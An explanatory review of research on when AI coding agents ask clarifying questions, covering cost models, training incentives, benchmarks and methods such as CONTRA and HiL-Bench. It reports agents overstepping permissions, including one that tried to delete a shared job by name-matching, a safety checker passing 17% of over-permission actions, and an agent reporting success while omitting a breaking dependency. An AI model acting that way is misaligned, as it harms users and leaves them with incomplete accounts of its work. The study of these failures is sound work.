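If a guess has a 30% chance of being wrong and a wrong guess means redoing 40 minutes of work, guessing wastes 12 minutes on average, so a 3-minute question is worth asking. It isn't worth asking if the chance is 5% and the work takes 10 minutes to redo, because guessing then wastes only half a minute on average.

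Some answers don't help, because the user doesn't know or the question was too general. If the answer settles the matter with probability $a$, the assistant should ask only when

$$a\,pR>c$$

In the first example, a vague question with a one-in-five chance of a useful answer saves 2.4 minutes on average but takes 3. So "Can you provide more details?" may be a bad question even when the request is unclear.

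The estimated loss from a wrong guess should include everything the user loses, such as the time it takes to discover the mistake. If a mistaken deletion would take an eight-hour day to repair, a 1% chance of error justifies a 3-minute question, because the expected loss is 4.8 minutes. Asking can also waste a lot of time. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about a column name may lose the whole night, when it could have picked a name and mentioned it in the morning.

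A low rate of questions is therefore a problem only when the model skips questions that pass this test. Most of the proposed causes would make a model act as if $p$ or $R$ were smaller, or $c$ larger, than it really is.

### Raters who judge a single reply

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that models rarely ask clarifying questions because of how developers collect human preferences. Raters usually see a conversation and compare possible next responses. A finished answer looks useful immediately, but the value of a question depends on what the assistant would do with the user's reply, which raters never see.

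Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to the request "remove old users". One reply is code that uses the last login date, and the other asks whether to use the last login or the creation date. If 60 raters take "old" to mean the last login, they see the code they wanted and have little reason to prefer the question. Even if the other 40, who had the creation date in mind, all choose the question, most raters would still prefer the code. If the raters could answer the question and see the resulting code, the question could satisfy all 100 of them, while the guess would satisfy only 60.

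Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this idea, with language models playing the users. They tested it on factual questions that people had typed into Google, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they used an existing reward model, which predicts the reply people would prefer and had learned from 3.8 million single-reply comparisons. Each method ranked several possible clarifying questions, and the researchers trained the models towards the higher-ranked ones. The scores show how well the final answers matched what the simulated users wanted, from 0 to 100:

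| How the researchers ranked the questions | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking (before preference training) | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Outcome of the simulated conversation | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The reward model was poor at identifying which question would help. But every model in this comparison always asked a question, so the result doesn't show that single-reply ratings make models ask less often. The paper presents that claim as speculation.

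A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of questions and finished answers, with raters judging single replies for one copy and completed conversations for the other. If both copies asked clarifying questions equally often, rating single replies would not explain why models rarely ask. Zhang and colleagues trained a model only with ratings of completed conversations, and it asked more often than before.

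Even if the explanation is right, preference training doesn't have to suppress questions. Developers can tell raters to reward good questions, and Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Such training choices may be one reason models from different developers differ so much in how often they ask.

### Training with nobody to ask

Reinforcement learning on code gives models a more straightforward reason to guess. Tests decide the reward, and there is usually no user to answer questions. A model that guesses correctly one time in ten gets an average reward of 0.1, while one that stops to ask gets nothing. Training therefore favours guessing, even if only one guess in a hundred is right.

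The choice of training tasks probably also makes models less likely to ask clarifying questions. Tests can grade a solution fairly only if the instructions specify what the tests check, so developers have reason to remove unclear tasks. A model trained on the remaining tasks learns that proceeding without asking is nearly always correct.

Ji and colleagues, who built UnderSpecBench, argue that rewarding completion selects for a bias towards action. They tested finished models and did not train any, so they have not shown that the reward causes the bias. Qwen 3 Coder, which never chose to ask in *Ambig-SWE*, fits their argument well.

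Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation as easily. It ended 38–45% of its UnderSpecBench runs with a question, even though it presumably also went through reinforcement learning on code. If such training discourages questions, other training can evidently outweigh it. Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a model on the same unclear tasks, one with a simulated user and one without. They could also test versions saved at different stages of an ordinary training run. If the explanation is right, later versions should ask fewer questions.

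### Benchmarks that reward a lucky guess

Most coding benchmarks give one point for a program that passes the tests and none for anything else. On a task with two readings, an assistant that guesses right 60% of the time averages 0.6 points, while one that stops to ask scores zero. Suppose a benchmark also subtracted $\lambda$ points for each wrong guess. With a probability $g$ of guessing right, guessing would still pay as long as

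$$g-\lambda(1-g)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \lambda<\frac{g}{1-g}$$

At $g=0.6$, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points before stopping to ask gave the better score.

Ji and colleagues published enough figures to show how much the scoring matters. In this table, the third column subtracts the share of runs that overstepped from the share that succeeded safely, which amounts to a penalty of one point:

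| Harness and model | Safe success | Safe success minus oversteps | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | −9.5 | 1.7% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | −6.9 | 10.5% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | −5.6 | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | −8.1 | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | −17.1 | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 ranks first when only successes are counted, and it almost never asks clarifying questions. With the penalty included, it falls to fourth, and the agent that asked most often ranks first. All five scores are then negative, so an agent that did nothing would beat all of them. The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and deleting the wrong database should carry a far larger penalty than mislabelling an issue.

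Benchmarks affect models only through developers, who use scores to choose between versions and to advertise them. Benchmarks therefore probably have some influence on how often models ask questions, but no published study appears to show that a developer chose a model that asked fewer clarifying questions because it scored higher.

### Missing the gap, or noticing it and carrying on

An assistant may skip a clarifying question because it hasn't noticed that anything is missing, or it may notice and guess anyway. The code can look the same in both cases.

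Small models seem to have trouble noticing ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to decide when to ask a clarifying question, and its decisions matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time. A separate model trained only to make this decision reached 59.0%. Always asking would have scored 59.8%, since 1,172 of the 1,960 test questions were ambiguous. Llama 3.1 70B had similar trouble with the programming issues in *Ambig-SWE*, asking about complete issues roughly as often as incomplete ones.

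Claude Sonnet 4 behaved differently in the same test, missing far fewer gaps and asking fewer needless questions when given a stronger prompt. That prompt contained no information about any particular issue, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of the gaps, and under the milder prompt it either didn't check for them or carried on regardless.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example, adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared group of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Having to compare names was good evidence that it didn't know which job the user meant, but it seems to have carried on anyway. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the records of UnderSpecBench runs, where agents given a vague target inferred a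 plausible object from the project and acted on it without confirming the choice.

To separate the two causes, researchers could ask a model to list what an instruction leaves open, then give the same instruction to a fresh copy as an ordinary task. If the model lists an ambiguity but the copy guesses, the copy didn't guess because it was unable to recognise the ambiguity. It may not have checked for one, however, because nothing told it to. The reasoning that models write during ordinary tasks would be better evidence, if it reflects what actually determined their choice.

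### The same model in two harnesses

The same model may ask far more often in one harness than in another, so training can't explain every difference. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, its maker's harness, and in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. It stopped with a plan or a trial run that changed nothing in 25.7% of OpenCode runs, compared with 18.6% of Codex runs.

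Ji and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from whether the harness gives the model a tool for asking the user questions. A model with this tool can call it as easily as it runs a command, while a model without it has to write a question unprompted and end its turn. They didn't test one harness with the tool switched on and off, and harnesses also differ in their standing instructions, so the conjecture is still open.

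The harness made less difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, and the three models that shared OpenCode differed widely in how often they asked. Ji and colleagues conclude that the tendency to ask depends mainly on the model, and that the harness affects whether this tendency results in a question.

The extra questions didn't make Codex-5.1-mini safer. It overstepped about equally often in both harnesses and had fewer safe successes in Codex. The test exaggerates the loss of safe successes because a question ended the run, whereas a real user could have replied. But oversteps should have fallen if the model had asked mainly in runs that were about to go wrong.

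A harness can also reduce needless questions, as the gap between Claude Code and OpenHands in the *CONTRA* tests suggests.

### Instructions to keep going

Some products are designed to work without interruptions. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a Goal mode in Codex, in which the agent plans, acts, tests and reviews repeatedly until the result meets the success criteria. Claude Code has similar commands, including `/goal` and `/loop`. Osmani advises against vague goals in these modes, because the software must be able to measure when to stop. If the stopping condition is a set of tests, the agent won't stop for an unclear requirement that no test covers.

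Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions, also encourages the agent to keep working. When the second model blocks an action, the harness returns the refusal with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent can recover without waiting for the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the decision to the user. If there is no user interface, the harness ends the run.

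These designs respond to the complaint that agents stop too readily. An instruction meant to prevent needless stops could also prevent necessary ones. That probably depends on the wording, because "finish the job" doesn't forbid questions the way "never ask" does.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve every command soon stop reading them. Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless.

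An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and risked nothing of their own, so owners of a real project might reject such commands more often. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

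Many users had already turned off permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. In August 2026, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

Clarifying questions differ from permission prompts, however. To answer a permission prompt, the user often has to work out what a command does before deciding whether the agent may run it. A clarifying question is about what the user wants, which the user usually knows best. Anthropic's own data suggest that people treat the two differently, since users rejected 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Approval fatigue is therefore a good reason to remove routine prompts, but a weak reason to leave out one specific question about what to build.

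A model that checks actions in place of a person can still misjudge what a vague request permits. Anthropic's checker isn't supposed to accept "clean up my branches" as permission for a mass deletion. In a test on 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user permitted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something in the conversation as consent when it wasn't. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

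### What developers tell their models about asking

OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

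OpenAI is more specific about agents in *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), where it expects them to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In terms of the cost rule, an agent should guess when $R$ is small and take care when it is large.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, one of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared this version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the policy on clarifying questions has probably not changed much.

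Anthropic uses an equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, in training Claude. It tells the model to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also lists asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. More generally, it says that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice.

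OpenAI and Anthropic want much the same behaviour, but OpenAI's guidance for agents focuses on the consequences of a wrong assumption, while Anthropic's focuses on whether the request is really ambiguous. Anthropic is also more explicit that asking too many questions is a fault. The phrases "as appropriate" and "genuine ambiguity" don't specify when a model should ask, so the examples and rewards used in training probably matter more than the wording.

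### Questions in everyday use of Claude Code

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude Code asked for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, as the cost rule predicts. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a wrong guess in one of these wastes little work because the user is often still at the keyboard and can correct it at once. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and a wrong assumption at the start of one could waste most of the work.

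Users' reasons for interrupting Claude Code give a rough idea of the questions it failed to ask. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of these users were probably providing information that the agent should have asked for. In other cases, the agent may have made an ordinary mistake or had no way of knowing that information was missing. Another 5% of interruptions came from users who changed their requirements during the task, which an earlier question would seldom have prevented.

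Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Newer users let every action run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works only if someone is watching and the mistake is visible before the agent finishes.

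## Ways to make assistants ask when they should

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that prompting models to ask questions works for some models and not for others. Researchers have therefore tried other methods, such as comparing several programs, adding a second agent that looks for gaps, and rewarding useful questions in training. Commercial tools mostly rely on letting the user correct the agent before it edits anything.

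### Comparing several programs

When a request is clear, a model that answers it several times usually writes programs that look different but behave alike. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this to detect unclear requests:

1. A model writes a few test inputs, and ordinary software makes many more by altering them slightly, for example by repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the same request.
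3. The software runs all the programs on the same inputs. If the outputs match, the model doesn't ask anything.
4. If the outputs differ, the model compares the programs, works out what the request left open and asks the user about it. It then writes the final program using the answer.

Suppose the request is to "return the second-largest number in a list", and the model writes two programs:

```python
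def program_a(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

def program_b(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

Program A counts a repeated number each time it appears, and program B counts it once. Both return 2 for `[1, 4, 2]`. But for `[1, 4, 2, 4]`, where 4 is repeated, A returns 4 and B returns 2. Because of this difference, the model asks whether repeated numbers should count separately.

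Both programs crash on `[7]` because a list with one number has no second-largest number. The user might prefer an empty result, but because both programs fail the same way, the method doesn't detect that the instructions leave this case unspecified.

It can also miss the question about repeats. If 95% of the model's programs count repeats once, five programs will all agree about 77% of the time. That would do little harm if 95% of users wanted the same thing, but a model can strongly prefer a reading that many users don't share.

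*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) summarises research by Richter and Papadakis, which found that models often settled on one reading of an incomplete task and kept to it. That reading was wrong on 10–16% of tasks in MBPP and 18–32% in LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. Because a model's programs may all share the same wrong reading, a question based on differences between them can miss the point that matters. On altered MBPP tasks, one round of clarification raised the success rate to 37–77%.

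The method helped the models of its time. GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems rose from 70.96% to 80.80% when ten people answered its questions. With simulated users, its average across four benchmarks rose from 68.02% to 75.75%.

Bugs can cause needless questions. If each of five programs has a 10% chance of a bug that shows up in the tests, at least one will be faulty 41% of the time, even when the request is clear. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, by Suri, Mathur and colleagues, addresses a similar problem in agents that call tools. It separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions.

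### A second agent that looks for gaps

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) split the work between two agents. A Main Agent explores the project and edits the code. An Intent Agent follows the record of that work and looks for missing information that only the user can supply.

They tested this on SWE-bench Verified issues with details removed. The original version, from March 2026, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands. A revision in June added open models, and its abstract, like the original one, gives 69.40% as the share of issues that *Ask or Assume?* resolved with two agents. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the revised paper, reports these results:

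| Setting | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete issue, no questions | 54.80% | Not given |
| Incomplete issue, one agent that can ask | 61.20% | 61.60% |
| Incomplete issue, two agents | 69.40% | 69.40% |
| Complete issue | 70.40% | 72.80% |

With two agents, Claude asked questions on 344 of the 500 issues (68.8%). It solved 120 of the other 156, compared with 121 for the agent that couldn't ask. The totals imply that it solved 227 of the 344 issues it asked about, compared with 153 for the agent that couldn't ask, so the whole gain came from those issues.

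Kimi K2.6 asked about 87% of the issues. It averaged 8.71 questions per task, while Claude averaged 3.06 on the tasks where it asked anything. The two models solved the same share of issues, so most of Kimi's extra questions probably achieved little.

Adding the second agent also made Claude ask earlier. With a single agent, 43.9% of its questions came late in the run. With two agents, 41.8% came early and 43.4% in the middle. An early question saves more work, but an agent may need to read some code before it can see what is missing.

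### Testing a question before asking it

An agent that reads instructions to look for gaps can find them even when every sampled program fills them in the same way. It can also list far too many. Mitsui planted an open question in short requirements and had a model review them for open questions. The model found the planted question in all 30 reviews, but a typical review listed seven points, and only 17.3% of all the points concerned the planted question.

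*CONTRA* filters clarifying questions by reading the request and then running code. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, and discards those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. It then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. For each input, an answer's result is the output that at least two of its three programs produce. If the two answers never lead to different results, the method drops the question.

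In the earlier example, one possible question is what to return for a list with a single number. The model would write three programs that return nothing and three that return the number. The two groups give different results for `[7]`, so the question is kept, although ClarifyGPT would have missed it. Requiring two programs to agree also makes it less likely that a single bug causes a needless question.

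The researchers compared four methods on *ClarifyCodeBench*, including 80 problems with complete instructions. Each method could ask up to five questions per problem. These are averages for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Questions that found a new missing detail | Missing details the model asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| *Ask or Assume?* | 33.0% | 23.6% |
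| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| *CONTRA* | 45.4% | 38.0% |

The second agent from *Ask or Assume?* helped much less here than on SWE-bench Verified. One likely reason is that these problems are short and self-contained, so there is no project to explore and the Intent Agent has little record of work to read.

With *CONTRA*, models asked better questions, but they still overlooked more than 60% of the missing details and their code barely improved. GPT-5.5 asked about 15.1% of the missing details with a prompt alone and 36.7% with *CONTRA*, but its share of correct programs rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Models often guess these details correctly, and an answer doesn't help if the model makes another mistake.

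Mitsui uses the same kind of contrast. The model writes two throwaway programs that differ on one open point and looks for an input on which they disagree. If the task is to find the second-largest number in a list, it could show the user `[1, 4, 2, 4]` and ask whether the result should be 4 or 2. The user's answer then becomes a test, so they don't have to answer the same question again.

In 40 tasks with one planted ambiguity each, two models found an input for which the two readings give different results 92.5% of the time. When the researcher later gave the models the recorded choice, all 210 programs they wrote followed it on that input. An ordinary test suite is a poor substitute, because 42.7% of 600 model-written suites had no test that could distinguish the two readings.

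### Rewarding useful questions

Developers can also train a model to ask. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* describes ClarifyCoder, a version of the open model DeepSeek Coder tuned on synthetic examples of unclear problems. But imitating examples may not be enough. In *Asking What Matters*, a small model trained only on example questions raised a coding agent's success rate from 22.4% to just 24.2%.

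In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning. Each task requires the agent to change software or write a database query, and has three to five gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but "quick" isn't defined anywhere. The agent can question a simulated person, who gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps.

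During training, each question that targeted a gap earned 0.3 points. An irrelevant question, or one about a gap the agent had already resolved, cost 0.1. At the end, the agent received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about:

$$R=0.3\,u-0.1\,w+\frac{d}{b}$$

Here $u$ is the number of useful questions, $w$ the number of wasted ones, $d$ the number of gaps the agent asked about and $b$ the total number of gaps. A reward that simply counted questions would teach the model to ask as many as possible. On a task with four gaps, the two approaches compare as follows:

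| What the agent asks | 0.3 points for any question | Trinh and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 4 useful questions | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 useful and 16 irrelevant questions | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| 20 irrelevant questions | 6.0 | −2.0 |

The reward still encourages questions that probably won't help. With four gaps, a useful question adds 0.3 points plus 0.25 for coverage, and a wasted one subtracts 0.1, so asking increases the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty for wasted questions.

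The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, separately on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. In both areas, a larger share of its questions was useful, it asked about more of the gaps, and it solved more tasks within three attempts. Training on either kind of task also improved its questions on the other, though by less than training on the same kind.

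Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, since knowing which database terms tend to be vague wouldn't help with a software project. But every task had at least three gaps, so the model may partly have learned that a few questions are always worth asking. Testing it on tasks with no gaps would show whether it also learned when not to ask. With 30 test tasks of each kind, one extra success changes the result by more than three percentage points.

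*Asking What Matters* uses a more detailed reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which asks the user questions before a separate agent starts coding. The reward is an average of four scores, and a set of questions that falls below a minimum on one earns nothing:

- Non-redundancy falls when the issue already contains the answer. Without this check, a model told that a build "fails with exit code 1" could earn points by asking for the exit code.
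- Diversity falls when the model asks stock questions that would suit almost any issue.
- Answerability is the share of questions that the full version of the issue answers.
- Relevance is higher for the kinds of information most closely linked to successful fixes, especially error messages.

On 250 incomplete issues, the agent solved 36.8% with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three issues. CLARITI asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 compared with GPT-5's 5.1. When given the complete issues, the agent solved 41.6%. CLARITI still had trouble with gaps that only someone with a deep understanding of the code would notice.

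*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. It rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, rather than questions that merely sound polite or fluent.

### Listing the readings with an answer for each

Saparina and Lapata's model avoids the need for a question by listing up to five readings of a request with an answer for each, such as the two database queries for the request about horror films and thrillers.

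The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, using different rewards for ambiguous and clear requests:

$$R_{\text{ambiguous}}=\frac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{all valid answers}},\qquad R_{\text{clear}}=\frac{\text{valid answers found}}{\text{answers listed}}$$

If the film request has two valid queries, finding one earns a reward of 0.5 and finding both earns 1. If a request has only one meaning, giving the right query earns 1, but adding a second query lowers the reward to 0.5. This encourages the model to look for other readings without inventing them. Training needs only the correct answers, because software can run each query and compare the results.

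On Ambrosia, a benchmark of database requests, the results were:

| Model | Ambiguous requests: found every valid query | Clear requests: share of listed queries that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, prompt only | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| 235B, prompt only | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| 4B, trained on example answers | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| 4B, reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 74.7% |

The reinforcement-learning version also did best on a second benchmark that it hadn't trained on, finding every valid query for 49.1% of requests. The version trained on examples did so for only 9.1%, probably because it had learned patterns specific to Ambrosia.

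A list of interpretations is useful only if each answer matches the interpretation beside it. Three people checked 92 pairs of descriptions and queries from Ambrosia, and in 91.7% of their judgements the query matched its description. In some of the other cases, the model described an interpretation correctly but wrote a query for something else.

The method works best when answers are short and the choices are few. Three independent choices with two options each give eight possible programs, but an assistant could settle them with three questions. A coding agent also can't delete a different branch for each reading of an instruction and then let the user choose. It could instead list the readings before it acts, which is close to what a plan mode does.

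### Plan modes, question tools and project instructions

In a plan mode, the user can correct a wrong assumption in the plan before the agent edits anything. Codex users can start this mode with the `/plan` command, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, and Claude Code has a similar mode.

A plan helps only if it shows the agent's assumption. "Remove duplicate orders, keeping the latest" repeats the unclear word "latest" from the request, and a busy user would probably approve it. "Keep the row with the most recent date" shows how the agent interpreted that word.

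An agent may also not discover some gaps until after it has planned. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of database tasks, first with full access to the database and its documentation, then with only the task description. The model asked about 61% of the gaps with access and 11% without it. A plan mode that lets the agent explore the project should avoid much of this problem, but some gaps appear only when the agent runs its code.

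Agents need a way to ask questions while they work. Claude Code has a tool for this called AskUserQuestion, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes. Trinh and colleagues found that agents with such a tool seldom used it at the right time. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.0 question per database task, although each task had about four gaps.

Developers can also put standing instructions in a text file that the agent reads, such as `AGENTS.md` for Codex. The blog post suggests telling the agent to ask whenever a request has several valid readings, but an agent that followed this literally would ask about many choices that hardly matter. The post also says that guessing fails 91% of the time on ambiguous tasks. That figure comes from *ClarEval*'s artificially unclear tasks, so it doesn't apply to ordinary requests.

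The file is probably more useful for recording answers. A line such as "An old account is one with no login for 12 months" settles the question for every later task. But the line can go out of date, and an agent that follows it will then apply the wrong rule.

The post also proposes a script that warns about unclear terms before the agent uses a tool. It counts the classes in the project whose definitions contain words such as "service" or "handler", and stops with a warning if it finds more than three for any word. But it never checks whether the request contains that word, so in a large project it would stop with a warning on almost every task.

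A Claude Code plugin from the *CONTRA* team reviews decisions after the agent has finished. One model collects the decisions the agent reported, and another looks for decisions in the request and the changed code without seeing that report. On 40 small tasks from six Python projects, the two models found 262 decisions, 116 of which the agent had not reported. With the plugin, the agent's final messages included the gap in the request, the agent's choice and an alternative for 31 of 67 decisions, compared with 2 of 70 without it.

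In one example, a user asked an agent to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to a Python library. The agent reported success but didn't mention that the feature needed a newer version of another package than the one the project required. The documented feature would have failed for some of the library's users. The plugin listed this among five decisions for the user to review.

### The cost to the user

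Needless questions increase the time a user spends to find each missing detail. At the rates *CONTRA* reports, a user would answer about six of ClarifyGPT's questions for each one that found a missing detail, compared with about two of *CONTRA*'s. If each answer takes three minutes, finding a missing detail would take 18 minutes with ClarifyGPT and 7 with *CONTRA*. In the earlier example, a guess wasted 12 minutes on average, so answering questions would save time with *CONTRA* but not with ClarifyGPT.

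How readily an assistant should ask depends on the task, so some methods make this adjustable. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how much a request leaves unspecified on a scale from 0 to 1, and must ask if the score reaches a set threshold. A developer could set a low threshold for work on a live database and a high one for a job that runs overnight. This works only if the scores are reliable.

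Methods that avoid interrupting users give them more to read. The plugin found an average of more than six decisions per task, even though each task changed only one function and half of the tasks had complete instructions. Users might soon skim such lists, as many do with permission prompts. Saparina and Lapata's model also listed unnecessary interpretations, especially outside database work. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 40.7% of the answers it listed were right.

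Checking for gaps also takes computing time. In the Brotli example, the agent wrote the code in 40 seconds for $0.47. The report took another 90 seconds, and the review raised the total cost to $0.70. *CONTRA* writes six programs to test each question, though a faster version tests only the questions it is about to ask and needs 66–96% fewer checks.

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of the questions from GPT-5 and CLARITI. When the researchers removed answerability from CLARITI's reward, the agent's success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, almost as low as with no questions. Real users may know either more or less than the full issue contains.

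The questions users could answer tended to ask for something they could see or do, such as sharing an error message or giving the Python version. Few people reporting a bug could say what order the software's internal components run in. A choice between two concrete results, like the one Mitsui's method offers, should also be easier to answer than a question about how the code works, but Mitsui didn't test whether people answer it more accurately.

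## Evaluations that detect these failures

Most coding benchmarks use fully specified tasks and report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which an assistant's code passes the tests. Because these tasks leave nothing to ask about, an assistant that always guesses gets the same score as one that asks when necessary. Trinh and colleagues call the result a misleading loop, in which high scores encourage companies to deploy agents that then receive the unclear requests the benchmarks left out.

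Removing details from the instructions only partly solves the problem, because a lucky guess still scores the same as an informed answer. A wrong guess, a program that mixes two interpretations, and a run that ended in a loop also all score zero, so the pass rate doesn't show which failure occurred.

### HiL-Bench and gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, to make lucky guesses rare. Half of its 300 tasks are database queries and half are changes to software. Together they contain 1,131 gaps, nearly four per task. In 42% of the gaps a necessary value is missing, and in 36% the request has several valid readings. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a query about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

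Human annotators planted the gaps and rejected any that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They kept a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without help and at least one model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information. Many gaps appear only when the agent opens the relevant table or file.

The agent asks questions through a tool named `ask_human`. The tool passes each question to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, which compares it with the list of planted gaps and returns either a prewritten answer or the words "irrelevant question".

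The main measure, Ask-F1, combines two shares. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that those questions resolve:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 4/50, or 8%:

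$$\frac{2\times0.08\times0.80}{0.08+0.80}=0.145$$

The score is 14.5%, whereas a simple average of the two shares would be 44%. An agent therefore can't get a good score by asking about everything.

Ask-F1 gives a question that covers two gaps credit for only one, although a user might prefer one message to two. Under its formula, an agent that repeats a useful question five times keeps a precision of 100%, because each copy still targets a gap. Ask-F1 also weights every gap equally, whether a wrong guess would misname a column or delete a table.

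### How far the scores fell

Trinh and colleagues tested four models with complete information and then with the gaps and the question tool. The first two columns of figures give the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Tasks and model | Complete information | Gaps and question tool | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
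| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

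These figures come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones, 38% and 12%, for the best model on each kind of task.

The drops look large partly because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent that finds three gaps out of four fails the task, as does one that finds none, though the first is much more useful. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had the same chance of finding each one, it would find all four in a typical task about 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. The measured 39.3% is close to that.

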